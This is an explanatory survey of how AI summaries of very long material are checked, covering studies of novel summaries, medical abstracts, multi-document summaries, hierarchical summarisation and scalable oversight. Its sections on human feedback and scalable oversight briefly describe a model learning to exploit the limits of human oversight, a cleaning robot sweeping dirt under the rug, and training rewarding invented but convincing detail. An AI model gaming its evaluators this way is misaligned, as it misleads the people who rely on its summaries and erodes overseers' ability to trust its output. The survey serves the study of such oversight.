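# Supervising AI summaries of material too long for any human to review

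## Why can't a reviewer simply check the summary against the source?

AI systems now summarize books, interviews, police footage, computer code and the records of other AI systems, and people act on those summaries without going back to the originals. Supervising this work means finding out whether a summary is accurate and complete when nobody will read all the source material. The obvious method is to compare the summary with the original, which works well for a two-page memo but takes about a working day for a novel.

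In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had language models summarise 26 recent novels. The novels averaged 121,467 tokens and the summaries 594. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts it at roughly three quarters of an English word, so a novel of 120,000 tokens has about 90,000 words. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute on average. At that speed, a reader needs under two minutes for the summary but 346 minutes, a little under six hours, for the novel, without breaks or rereading.

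Six hours is also optimistic. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that people paid to read whole books took over 12 hours on average. Checking the summaries takes additional time. The readers Kim and colleagues hired had already finished the novels for pleasure, and they still needed about 11 hours to check five summaries of one book, or about two hours per summary, at a cost of $40 each.

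### What a check has to establish

The source is the long material being summarized, which here is the novel and elsewhere may be a transcript, video, codebase or log. A claim is one statement from the summary that a person can judge on its own as true or false of the source. *FABLES* split its summaries into about 24 claims each.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports a summary's claims. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict definition, which counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source or if the source does not state, strongly imply or logically entail it. So a claim can be correct and still unfaithful. Wu and colleagues report a case in which the model used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which is true in *Star Wars* but appeared nowhere in the passage it was summarising. A reviewer who knows the subject will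 tend to accept such claims without checking whether the source supports them.

An omission is something the reader needed from the source that the summary leaves out. One of the same project's summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, yet every sentence in a summary like that could be faithful to the source.

A reviewer can check some claims by looking up only the relevant passages, but other claims depend on the whole book. One summary in *FABLES* included the claim that a character named Patricia confronts another named June over a stolen manuscript. The annotator rejected it because Patricia never does. No single passage can show that, so a reviewer would have to know the whole book or search every scene with the two women in it to be sure. Another annotator, asked for quotations to back claims about writing style, remarked that an accurate citation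 "would be the whole book". Omissions are even harder to check because the summary contains no words to search for.

The model has no comparable difficulty taking in the material. Its limit is the context window, the largest amount of text it can handle at once. The models that Wu and colleagues used in 2021 had a window of 2,048 tokens, about six minutes' reading for a person. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* now lists 1 million tokens for its recent models. At Brysbaert's rate for non-fiction, 238 words a minute, a person would need more than fifty hours to read that much. One request can therefore produce a summary that would take over a week of full-time reading to check, though a large window doesn't guarantee that the summary is good.

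### Too long, or too many

A single novel can take longer to read than a reviewer has. Much of what AI systems summarise consists instead of sources that are each short enough to read, but there are far too many for a reviewer to read them all.

A police department can record far more video than one reviewer could watch. Officers in St. Paul, Minnesota, submitted 142,767 body-camera videos in the first three months of 2026, according to the St. Paul Police Department's *2026 – 1st Quarter BWC Report*. The average video lasts only about 11 minutes, but together they total 26,630 hours, enough to occupy about fifty people full-time for the quarter. The department's review committee looked at 120 of them, roughly one in 1,200, to check whether officers had followed the camera rules, not whether any summary was accurate.

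The largest recent example involving transcripts is a study by Anthropic. In December 2025, its AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with 80,508 users within a week, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Anthropic's model Claude then classified the answers. Even at five minutes per transcript, one person would need more than three years of working days to read them all. No one person could do it anyway, because the interviews took place in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

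*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In the leading open-source AI projects that the paper examined, output had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Engineers who barely look at the code rely on an AI system's account of what it does. One piece of work may consist of hundreds of changes by hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), each with its own long log.

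Length and volume need different remedies. When there are too many summaries to check, a reviewer can check a random sample properly and estimate the error rate of the rest. Sampling does little when each source is very long, because one proper check takes a day and twenty take a month. In that case, the source has to be split into pieces that a person can read, or something other than a person has to do the reading.

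The problem also arises with sources much shorter than a novel. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of those summaries, even though the sources in the datasets concerned averaged at most about 7,600 words, which takes about half an hour to read.

### Two kinds of harm

Someone may act on a summary that is wrong. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case out of four, AI models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. An AI-written police report in Utah turned an officer into a frog, according to a story on Techdirt's *draft one* page, but that mistake is less dangerous because any reader can see it is wrong without watching the video. A report that leaves out the handcuffs still reads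 well, so a reader would have to watch the video to notice the omission.

The other harm occurs earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model so that its outputs get high predicted scores. Suppose the people comparing two summaries of a novel have not read it. They can judge whether a summary is fluent, specific, confident and coherent, but not whether it is faithful. They may well prefer a summary with a vivid motive that the author never wrote to one that is accurate but a little vague. Training would then push the model towards inventing motives, even if nobody wants this and the model has no intention to deceive.

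Hiring more raters helps less than one might expect, because averaging their ratings only removes errors that differ from rater to rater. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people's mistakes can be correlated, and that a model in training can learn to exploit the limits of human oversight. Ten raters who haven't read the book are liable to miss the same errors in its summary, and averaging their ratings won't correct for this.

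### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a term that goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Bodkin and colleagues give its original sense as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI systems. The 2016 paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants an office that would satisfy a person who inspected it for hours. Nobody can do that after every practice run, so training has to use a signal that is easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can score well on that signal by sweeping the dirt under the rug. Approval of a summary by people who have not read the book is the same sort of signal.

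The definition of scalable oversight has since shifted its focus from limited human time to limited human ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise separates the cost of evaluating often from the difficulty of evaluating at all, and lists book summaries under difficulty.

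For novels, reviewers seem to lack time more than the ability to judge a summary. People who have read a book can generally judge a summary of it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, pairs of such readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summary was better, though that is well short of perfect agreement. With a large codebase or the log of a difficult research task, a reviewer may lack both the time and the ability. Bodkin and colleagues expect time to run short first, with the volume of material overwhelming human reviewers long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. They also say they know of no published work on extending human oversight to such volumes, and of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

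### Comparing with a summary that a person wrote

Research on summarisation has long had a way to score summaries without anyone consulting the source. A person writes a reference summary once, and software then measures how closely each machine summary resembles it. The best-known measure is ROUGE, which counts overlapping words. In its simplest form:

ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all N-word sequences in the reference)

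ROUGE-1 therefore counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. (Published scores usually also penalise a summary for words that the reference lacks.)

Suppose the reference reads "The captain kills the mate" and the machine writes "The mate kills the captain". All five words match, so ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1. Three of the four word pairs also match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. A summary that reads "A skipper murders his first officer" gets the story right but scores zero on both. Readers of the book summaries that Wu and colleagues tested reported mix-ups about who did what more often than any other fault.

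In the same study, the largest models beat every earlier system on BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, by three to four ROUGE points out of 100. But people who had read a separate set of 40 books rated the models' summaries of those books well below human-written ones. The two results don't contradict each other, since the books differ and ROUGE can rank systems correctly but reveal little about whether any of them is good enough to rely on. The highest ROUGE-1 score on BookSum came from a procedure that no one could use in practice, because it needed the reference summary to find the most closely overlapping sentences in the book and copy them.

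Better matching would fix only some of this. BERTScore, a newer measure, compares words by learned similarity of meaning, so it gives "skipper" some credit. But it still needs a reference summary, and someone has to read the book to write one. Reading took the readers in Wu and colleagues' study over 12 hours, and writing took another hour or more. Study guides provide ready-made references for a few hundred famous books, but Kim and colleagues point out that models have probably seen those books and their summaries during training, so a good result may reflect memory. No reference exists for last night's footage, this week's interviews or the log of a task that an agent finished a minute ago, and anyone with the time to write one would no longer need the machine's summary.

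The methods in use therefore replace the full reading with checks that take less human time. Hierarchical summarisation summarises each passage and then summarises the summaries, so that a person can judge each step against a text short enough to read. Judge models, which are language models that decide whether the source supports a claim, can check every claim in a summary, provided their verdicts are trustworthy. In a sampling audit, people check as many randomly chosen items as they have time for and use the results to estimate the error rate of the rest. Tests for omissions start from the source, for instance by using it to write questions and seeing whether the summary can answer them. In spot checks, a person compares one part of a summary with the matching part of the source, and the value of the check depends on how carefully they do it. AI critics and debaters look for faults in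 a summary or argue over it, and a person rules on the disputed points.

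## What do AI summaries of long material get wrong?

Each of those checks suits some errors better than others. A judge model that checks a summary claim by claim can't flag a chapter that the summary never mentions, and a spot check catches a mistake only if the checker opens a passage that reveals it. So it matters which errors summaries contain. The most detailed evidence for book-length sources is still a study from early 2024, in which Kim and colleagues had people who had read 26 novels check summaries written by models that are now old.

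### What readers found in 26 novels

All the novels were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models could not easily rely on memory. Five models wrote 130 summaries of the books, and GPT-4 split these into 3,158 claims. Fourteen readers labelled the claims as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave their reasons, and quoted the book where they could. The annotations cost $5,200.

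The table shows the share of each model's summaries that readers criticised for leaving out something important. The rest of each row consists of claims that readers could not verify.

| Model | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 7% | 2% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 12% | 8% | 81% |
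| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 13% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 17% | 11% | 65% |

Even Claude 3 Opus averaged about two claims per summary that the reader did not rate as fully faithful, and Mixtral averaged nearly nine. Only five of the 130 summaries had every claim rated faithful.

The researchers classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% got the state of a character or relationship wrong, 32% an event, and 11% a cause or its effect. The rest misdescribed the book as a whole or what a character was thinking. In one summary, "Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business", but in the novel the father bribes people so that Roman can have his dream job. In another, a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect "due to the meticulous nature of the murders". In the novel, he becomes a suspect because he had abused her. A checker who searched for his name would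 find that he is a suspect and might well not check the reason.

The book directly contradicted only 37% of these claims. For half of them, the reader had to put together several parts of the story or notice that nothing in it supported the claim. According to one summary, a character called Dean stirs up tensions with a palace server. The reader objected that the encounter shows another man being protective, and that nobody could infer tension from it. The judge models the researchers tried on the same claims did badly at spotting the false ones.

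More faithful models did not consistently write more complete summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the same share of faithful claims, but readers complained of omissions much more often with GPT-4 Turbo. They complained no more often with Mixtral, the least faithful of the five models, than with GPT-4. The most common omission was a key event, which was missing from 33% to 65% of summaries, depending on the model. Nearly a quarter of the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and by Mixtral left out a crucial character. These shares are probably too low, because they come from general comments in which readers did not try to list every omission.

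Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo took in 100,000 tokens or more at a time, often the whole novel, while the other three models worked through pieces of about 2,000 tokens. The larger window seems to have helped with chronology. Readers faulted the chronology in about a third of these two models' summaries and roughly half of the others'. The larger window may also have introduced a bias toward the end of the book, which got too much weight at the expense of the beginning in 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's. Checking only the last chapters would make such a summary look better than it is. Pages after the end of the story led every model except Claude 3 Opus to sometimes confuse characters with people named in the author's biography or the dedications, or to make up a story altogether.

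### Findings without their limits

A summary of a research paper can report the right finding and still mislead by leaving out the conditions attached to it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles they came from. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without specifying how many it applied to, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

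One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that it had no effect on body mass index. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the duration and the placebo, and added the word "safe".

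Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When AI models summarised the same abstracts, the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion was 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies mostly raised these numbers, to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 87 for DeepSeek, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may be the cause, but they did not test this.

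People exaggerate research findings too, so the researchers also compared the models with human summarisers. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published expert summaries of the 100 full articles. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The digest is a high standard for comparison, and a university press office might have done much worse.

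The measure also counts small changes in wording as overgeneralising. An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would be misled by that change, but the dulaglutide summary could change what a doctor prescribes. The percentages include both kinds of error, so the share of seriously misleading summaries must be lower than the totals, but the study gives no separate figure for it.

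### Many documents at once

Someone who summarises fifty interviews has to report what people said and how many said it. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested this with sets of two to ten news articles or conversations of about 750 words each. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, listed the points the documents made about a given subtopic. A judge model then matched each list against the points the researchers already knew were there.

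Up to 45% of the points in the news summaries and up to 75% of those in the conversation summaries matched nothing on the researchers' list. The researchers call all of these points hallucinated, which greatly overstates how much the models made up. When they read more than 700 of the points themselves, they found that most of the errors were empty generalities or true statements about some other subtopic. In the news summaries, fabrications made up between 0% and 9% of the errors, and subtle distortions of detail made up between 9% and 37%.

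Adding documents mainly made the summaries omit a larger share of the relevant points. It had little effect on the error rate for most models.

In one version of the test, the models had to report only points that several documents shared. Roughly 60% of all errors in the news summaries were points that the documents did not share. In a summary of interviews or public comments, this kind of error would present one person's remark as a common theme. In the other version, the researchers asked about a subtopic that none of the documents discussed and told the models to reply that they had found nothing. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79%. A manager who asks what customers think of a feature could therefore get a plausible answer even if no customer mentioned it.

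The opposite error is to leave out what only a few people said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives, and asked each participant whether most Americans would disagree with them. Models then summarised each set of 1,000. A judge model, trained on thousands of human ratings, scored how well the summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

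Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The gaps were similar, at 0.03 and 0.04, when software picked out unusual opinions by their content, even though it mostly picked different people. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the effect. The 0.08 gap is comparable to the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's main comparison, which was 0.05 to 0.1 on most of its measures.

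Some of this loss is inherent in summarizing, since a view held by three people in a thousand can't get as much space as one held by six hundred. The judge model is also imperfect. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, and it may give opinions low scores just because they are vague. But if an objection is missing from the summary, a reader can't conclude that nobody raised it.

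### Which errors have become rarer

Some recent studies found little or no outright invention. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements about the contributions of 50 research papers. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports on a task similar to summarising, answering questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no invented or distorted statements in 75 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had 68 omissions compared with those of human experts. They also included 51 points that the experts had left out, all of which the papers supported, so some of the omissions may reflect different views of what was worth saying.

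Other figures look much worse. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. In its results for models from late 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 had hallucination rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, so a more capable model is not necessarily more faithful. Rates rose with article length.

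Part of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. Vectara reports the share of summaries that its own detector flags, while *SciZoom* reports the share of individual statements. Suppose each claim in a summary has an independent 0.5% chance of being false. A summary with 20 claims then has a chance of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of containing at least one false claim. Vectara's detector will also make mistakes, and because Vectara's prompt forbids the models to infer anything, it may flag some summaries for reasonable inferences.

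None of these sources is as long as a novel. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a comparison that includes very long Chinese fiction along with science articles, news, recorded talks and EU law. Annotators compared summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models with human-written ones, without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher out of five on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. These scores are relative, so they can't be converted into an error rate. Liu and colleagues say the errors that persist are subtle, such as a changed quantity, a reversed cause or events in the wrong order. The mistake about the ex-boyfriend in 2024 was similar.

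Length still makes some errors more likely. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with questions about people and things that did not exist in the documents. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, made up an answer about 1% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, every model did so at least 10% of the time. The test used questions rather than requests for summaries, but Belem and colleagues found the same fault when they asked for summaries of absent topics. There is also some evidence that having the text doesn't always help. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually summarized famous books better with the full text than from memory, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others the summary from memory was often better. Models judged the summaries, so people who know the books still need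 to confirm the result.

The best figures from products in everyday use come from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that 31.3% of 565 notes from three such products had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three products also invented physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

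Omissions now far outnumber invented claims, at least in clinical work. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 statements that the record did not support. Models may not be leaving out more than they used to. Readers of the 2024 summaries of novels complained of omissions in more than half of them, and if false claims become rarer, omissions will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

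### Why an omission is harder to notice

Finding an omission takes more steps than checking a claim, because an omission leaves no words to search for. Lin and colleagues point out that someone has to go through the source, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. The hospital records in their study averaged about 580 sentences per patient, so the first step alone takes far longer than reading the summary.

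The second step requires a judgement about what to include, which depends on who the reader is. An editor deciding whether to publish a crime novel needs to know who did it, while a bookseller writing a shelf card wants that left out. The summary doesn't show that there was a choice to make, and its prose reads just as smoothly when something is missing.

A study by Lin and colleagues offers indirect evidence that people miss many omissions until someone points to them. In the review of 147 chart summaries, clinicians flagged roughly one omission for every three summaries. For each of 25 hospital summaries, Lin and colleagues gave two clinicians a list of up to ten sentences that software had picked out as possibly missing. At least one of the two confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. The two reviews covered different kinds of summary and counted omissions differently,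 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Judge models have the same trouble with omissions, but worse. Fox and colleagues gave judge models pairs of clinical notes that differed in one fact and tested whether the models gave the flawed note the lower score. They did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

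People may not share that weakness in every setting. Fox and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. A physician knows what a clinical note should contain, so a missing allergy entry may stand out. Someone checking the summary of a novel, or of eighty interviews, has no standard list of contents to check it against.

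## Can the work be cut into pieces that a person can check?

A reviewer with no time to read a novel can still read one page and judge a summary of that page. Task decomposition therefore splits a job too large for anyone to supervise into pieces that a person can check, then combines the results.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It starts with a person and a weak model. The person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. This team should do better than the model alone, so training teaches the model to give the team's answers by itself. The process then repeats with the improved model and slightly harder questions. The person only has to know how to split a question and combine the answers,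 and never has to judge the answer to the whole question at once.

The method could also work for sources too long for the person to read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person can ask about smaller and smaller parts of the document until each question depends on a single fact.

Their experiments were much simpler than that. One of the five tasks gave the model a fixed way of shuffling up to 64 items and asked where a given item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find its place after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, then where an item starting there ends up after another 10. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while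 the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split up real tasks. Shuffling is an unusually easy case, because the only thing that matters about the first 10 shuffles is where the item is afterwards. What matters about the first half of a novel can't be stated as briefly.

The finished model also answers in one go, perhaps using a method quite unlike the person's, so it leaves no subanswers to inspect. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person and model, working as a team, therefore also examine the model each time it changes.

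### OpenAI's tree of summaries

In 2021, Wu and colleagues applied task decomposition to novels. A program cut every book the same way, into passages of about 600 tokens, which avoided the problem of deciding how to split the task. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then condensed 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries at a time into one of at most 192 tokens. At higher levels, it condensed up to eight summaries at a time into one of at most 384 tokens, until a single summary remained. This method, called hierarchical summarisation, isn't specific to novels. Anthropic, for example, applies it to records of how people use its models.

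A passage from the middle of a book makes little sense by itself, so the model also receives the summaries of earlier parts, as many as fit in its context window. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for instance, it has the text of those pages and the most recent summaries from pages 1 to 4.

People supervised individual summaries, each of which was a node in the tree. For some nodes, a labeller wrote a summary and the model learned to imitate it. For others, the model wrote two summaries, the labeller chose the better one, and the choices were used for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that these labellers had read the text being summarised.

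A labeller needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage, and then either four minutes to write a summary or a minute and a half to compare two. Reading and summarising a whole book took more than fifty times as long as one of these tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that the labour spent on their roughly 100,000 judgements would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

The researchers first trained the model on passages from the openings of books, then added the first merged summary, and moved to the full tree of summaries only when the lower ones were reasonable. But a model trained only on the opening dozen or so passages of each book, and on the summary that merges them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree.

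### Following one path

A novel of 120,000 tokens can be cut into 200 passages of 600 tokens, each with its own short summary. These summaries are combined in groups of 12 or 13 to make 16 longer ones, which are combined in two groups of eight to make two more. Combining those two gives the final summary, for a total of 219.

Suppose a reviewer doubts one statement in the final summary. They can look for it in the two summaries below, then in the eight below the relevant one, and so on down to a passage. If every summary has the maximum length, they read:

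| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The final summary | 384 |
| The 2 summaries it condenses | 768 |
| The 8 summaries below one of those | 1,536 |
| The 12 or 13 passage summaries below one of those | about 1,600 |
| The original passage | 600 |
| Total | about 4,900 |

That is about 4% of the book, or a quarter of an hour's reading instead of nearly six hours.

This kind of check works well for exposing inventions, such as an argument between two characters that never takes place. The reviewer follows the argument down the tree until it disappears, rather than searching the whole book for it. If it appears in a summary but not in the text the model was summarizing, the model made it up at that step.

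But the reviewer has seen only one of 200 passages and checked four of the 219 summaries against their inputs. A scene in another passage may contradict the statement. The reviewer may notice that one of those four summaries left out something important, but won't see what the other 215 left out.

Checking every node would mean reading the book and all the summaries, about 150,000 tokens, which is more than the book alone. Decomposition lets many people share that reading, or lets a few people check only some of the nodes. In either case, nobody needs to know the whole story, which causes several of the method's failures.

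### How good the summaries were

Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 of the most popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and about 15% received a 5. A 6 is similar to the average score for human-written summaries, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). On average, the model's summaries still scored far below the human ones, and readers of the same book agreed often enough that the gap wasn't just a matter of taste.

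Ratings for whole-book summaries were also significantly lower than ratings for the individual tasks in the tree, so someone who looked only at the task ratings would have thought the system much better than it was.

More training at the higher levels didn't solve this. The last version of the largest model was noticeably worse than the one before, and the researchers couldn't establish why. One possible reason is that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Their judgements would then have become less reliable higher up the tree, where the input had already been summarised several times.

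The tree seems to have worked better for non-fiction. Only six of the 40 books were non-fiction, but four of those six ranked first, second, fourth and fifth by the ratings of the models' summaries.

### How errors pass every check

Labellers compared each summary only with the text directly below it, not with the whole book, so small losses can add up without anyone seeing a bad summary. If each of the four levels independently passes on a fact correctly 95% of the time, the fact reaches the final summary intact with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A labeller at any level would find 95% of the facts correct, but nearly one in five would be wrong or missing in the final summary.

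An error in a summary at the lowest level can also look correct to a labeller checking the next level up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A labeller one level up would see a proposal in the input and might well mark down a summary that left it out. Even a labeller checking the passage itself might miss the mistake, because they would have no more of the chapter than the model had.

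Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the whole part of the book it covers. Labellers would then have used the lower-level summaries only as a guide, and could have returned to the text whenever those summaries were confusing. The models' short context windows prevented this, and it would also have made the labellers' work harder.

Returning to the text would not help with everything, because some of what matters in a book isn't contained in any single passage. Wu and colleagues imagine love or resentment building up through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Every passage summary could reasonably leave its detail out, and the theme would be lost without an error at any node. A clue in a mystery can be lost in a similar way, because its importance only becomes clear after the model has summarised the passage and left the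 clue out.

A small experiment of theirs shows that a summary is much more likely to contain what a reader needs if the model knows in advance what that is. They searched the final summaries for answers to 100 questions about books and film scripts. The ordinary summaries contained the correct answer to 10. When the model had the question in front of it at every step of the tree, the number rose to 29.

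Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, found the same dependence with a recent model and much shorter texts. The model cut paragraphs to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences needed for one question. Accuracy on that question was 11.4 percentage points higher than when sentences were deleted at random, but accuracy on other questions about the same paragraphs was no better. In a paragraph about Pushkin, the model kept the sentences about his early literary recognition and dropped the one about his transfer from the capital in 1820. The model's selection did help with later questions about clinical trials, so the size of the loss depends on the material.

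Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate these losses with a formula:

overall fidelity = task fidelity × aggregation fidelity × model fidelity

Each term is a ratio of scores, normally between 0 and 1. Task fidelity is the best score anyone could get from perfect notes on each piece, divided by the score of a perfect answer. Aggregation fidelity is the share of that best score that the merging model achieves with perfect notes. Model fidelity is the share of the merging model's score that remains when it works from the imperfect notes that models write. If each is 0.9, overall fidelity is about 0.73.

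Checking single nodes can improve the notes and the merging, but it can't raise task fidelity, which depends on how much the notes can hold and what they are supposed to contain. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a search for the second-smallest number in a long list. Each worker has to report the two smallest numbers in its part, because a worker that reports only its second-smallest may discard the answer. A person can work out in advance what to keep from each part of the list, but often can't know what to keep from each part of a novel until the end.

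### Merging or updating

The main alternative to a tree is a running summary, which the model revises after each passage and compresses when it gets too long. Researchers still use both as standard methods, for instance in *BookAsSumQA* (2025). *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared them on 100 recently published books averaging 190,000 tokens, using GPT-4 to write the summaries. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries but not the books and marked everything that confused them. They found 353 problems in the tree summaries and 840 in the running ones. The running summaries contained more sentences, which explains part of the gap, but they still had about 22 problems per 100 sentences, compared with 13 for the tree summaries. They were also more detailed, and the annotators sometimes preferred them for that reason.

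The score that gives the paper its name automates this work. It is the share of a summary's sentences in which a language model finds nothing confusing. People who reviewed the flagged problems agreed with 78% of those from the software and 80% of those from the proofreaders. But neither the software nor the proofreaders consulted the books, so a clear and completely false summary could get a perfect score. Confusion sometimes signals a factual error, as in one summary where a character appeared to marry his brother to their mother. Even so, the comparison doesn't establish which method is more faithful.

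In theory, running summaries should produce more errors. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), a paper about combining search results, argues that merging pieces one after another can rewrite the earliest text again and again, while a tree limits the number of rewrites. In the 200-passage novel, a fact from the first page goes through four steps in the tree and up to 200 in a running summary. For the fact to have the same 81% chance of surviving 200 steps, each step would have to preserve it 99.9% of the time. That may be easier than it sounds, because an update that only adds a sentence is less risky than a merge that rewrites everything.

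### Newer ways of dividing the source

A model that merges summaries can't identify which details are wrong from the summaries alone. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) therefore gave the model key sentences from the source along with the summaries. They used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, on novels and court records of more than 100,000 tokens.

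They also checked the claims for one of the novels by hand. The book supported 72.7% of the claims in the summary made with the extra sentences and 59.1% of those in the summary made by ordinary merging, a difference of three claims in a summary of 22. Summaries made with the extra sentences also scored higher in an automatic comparison with expert summaries of 194 books, at 45.6 out of 100 against 42.2. When they removed the lower summaries and merged only sentences from the source, the share of correct claims fell to 48.8%. These summaries tended to dwell on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes.

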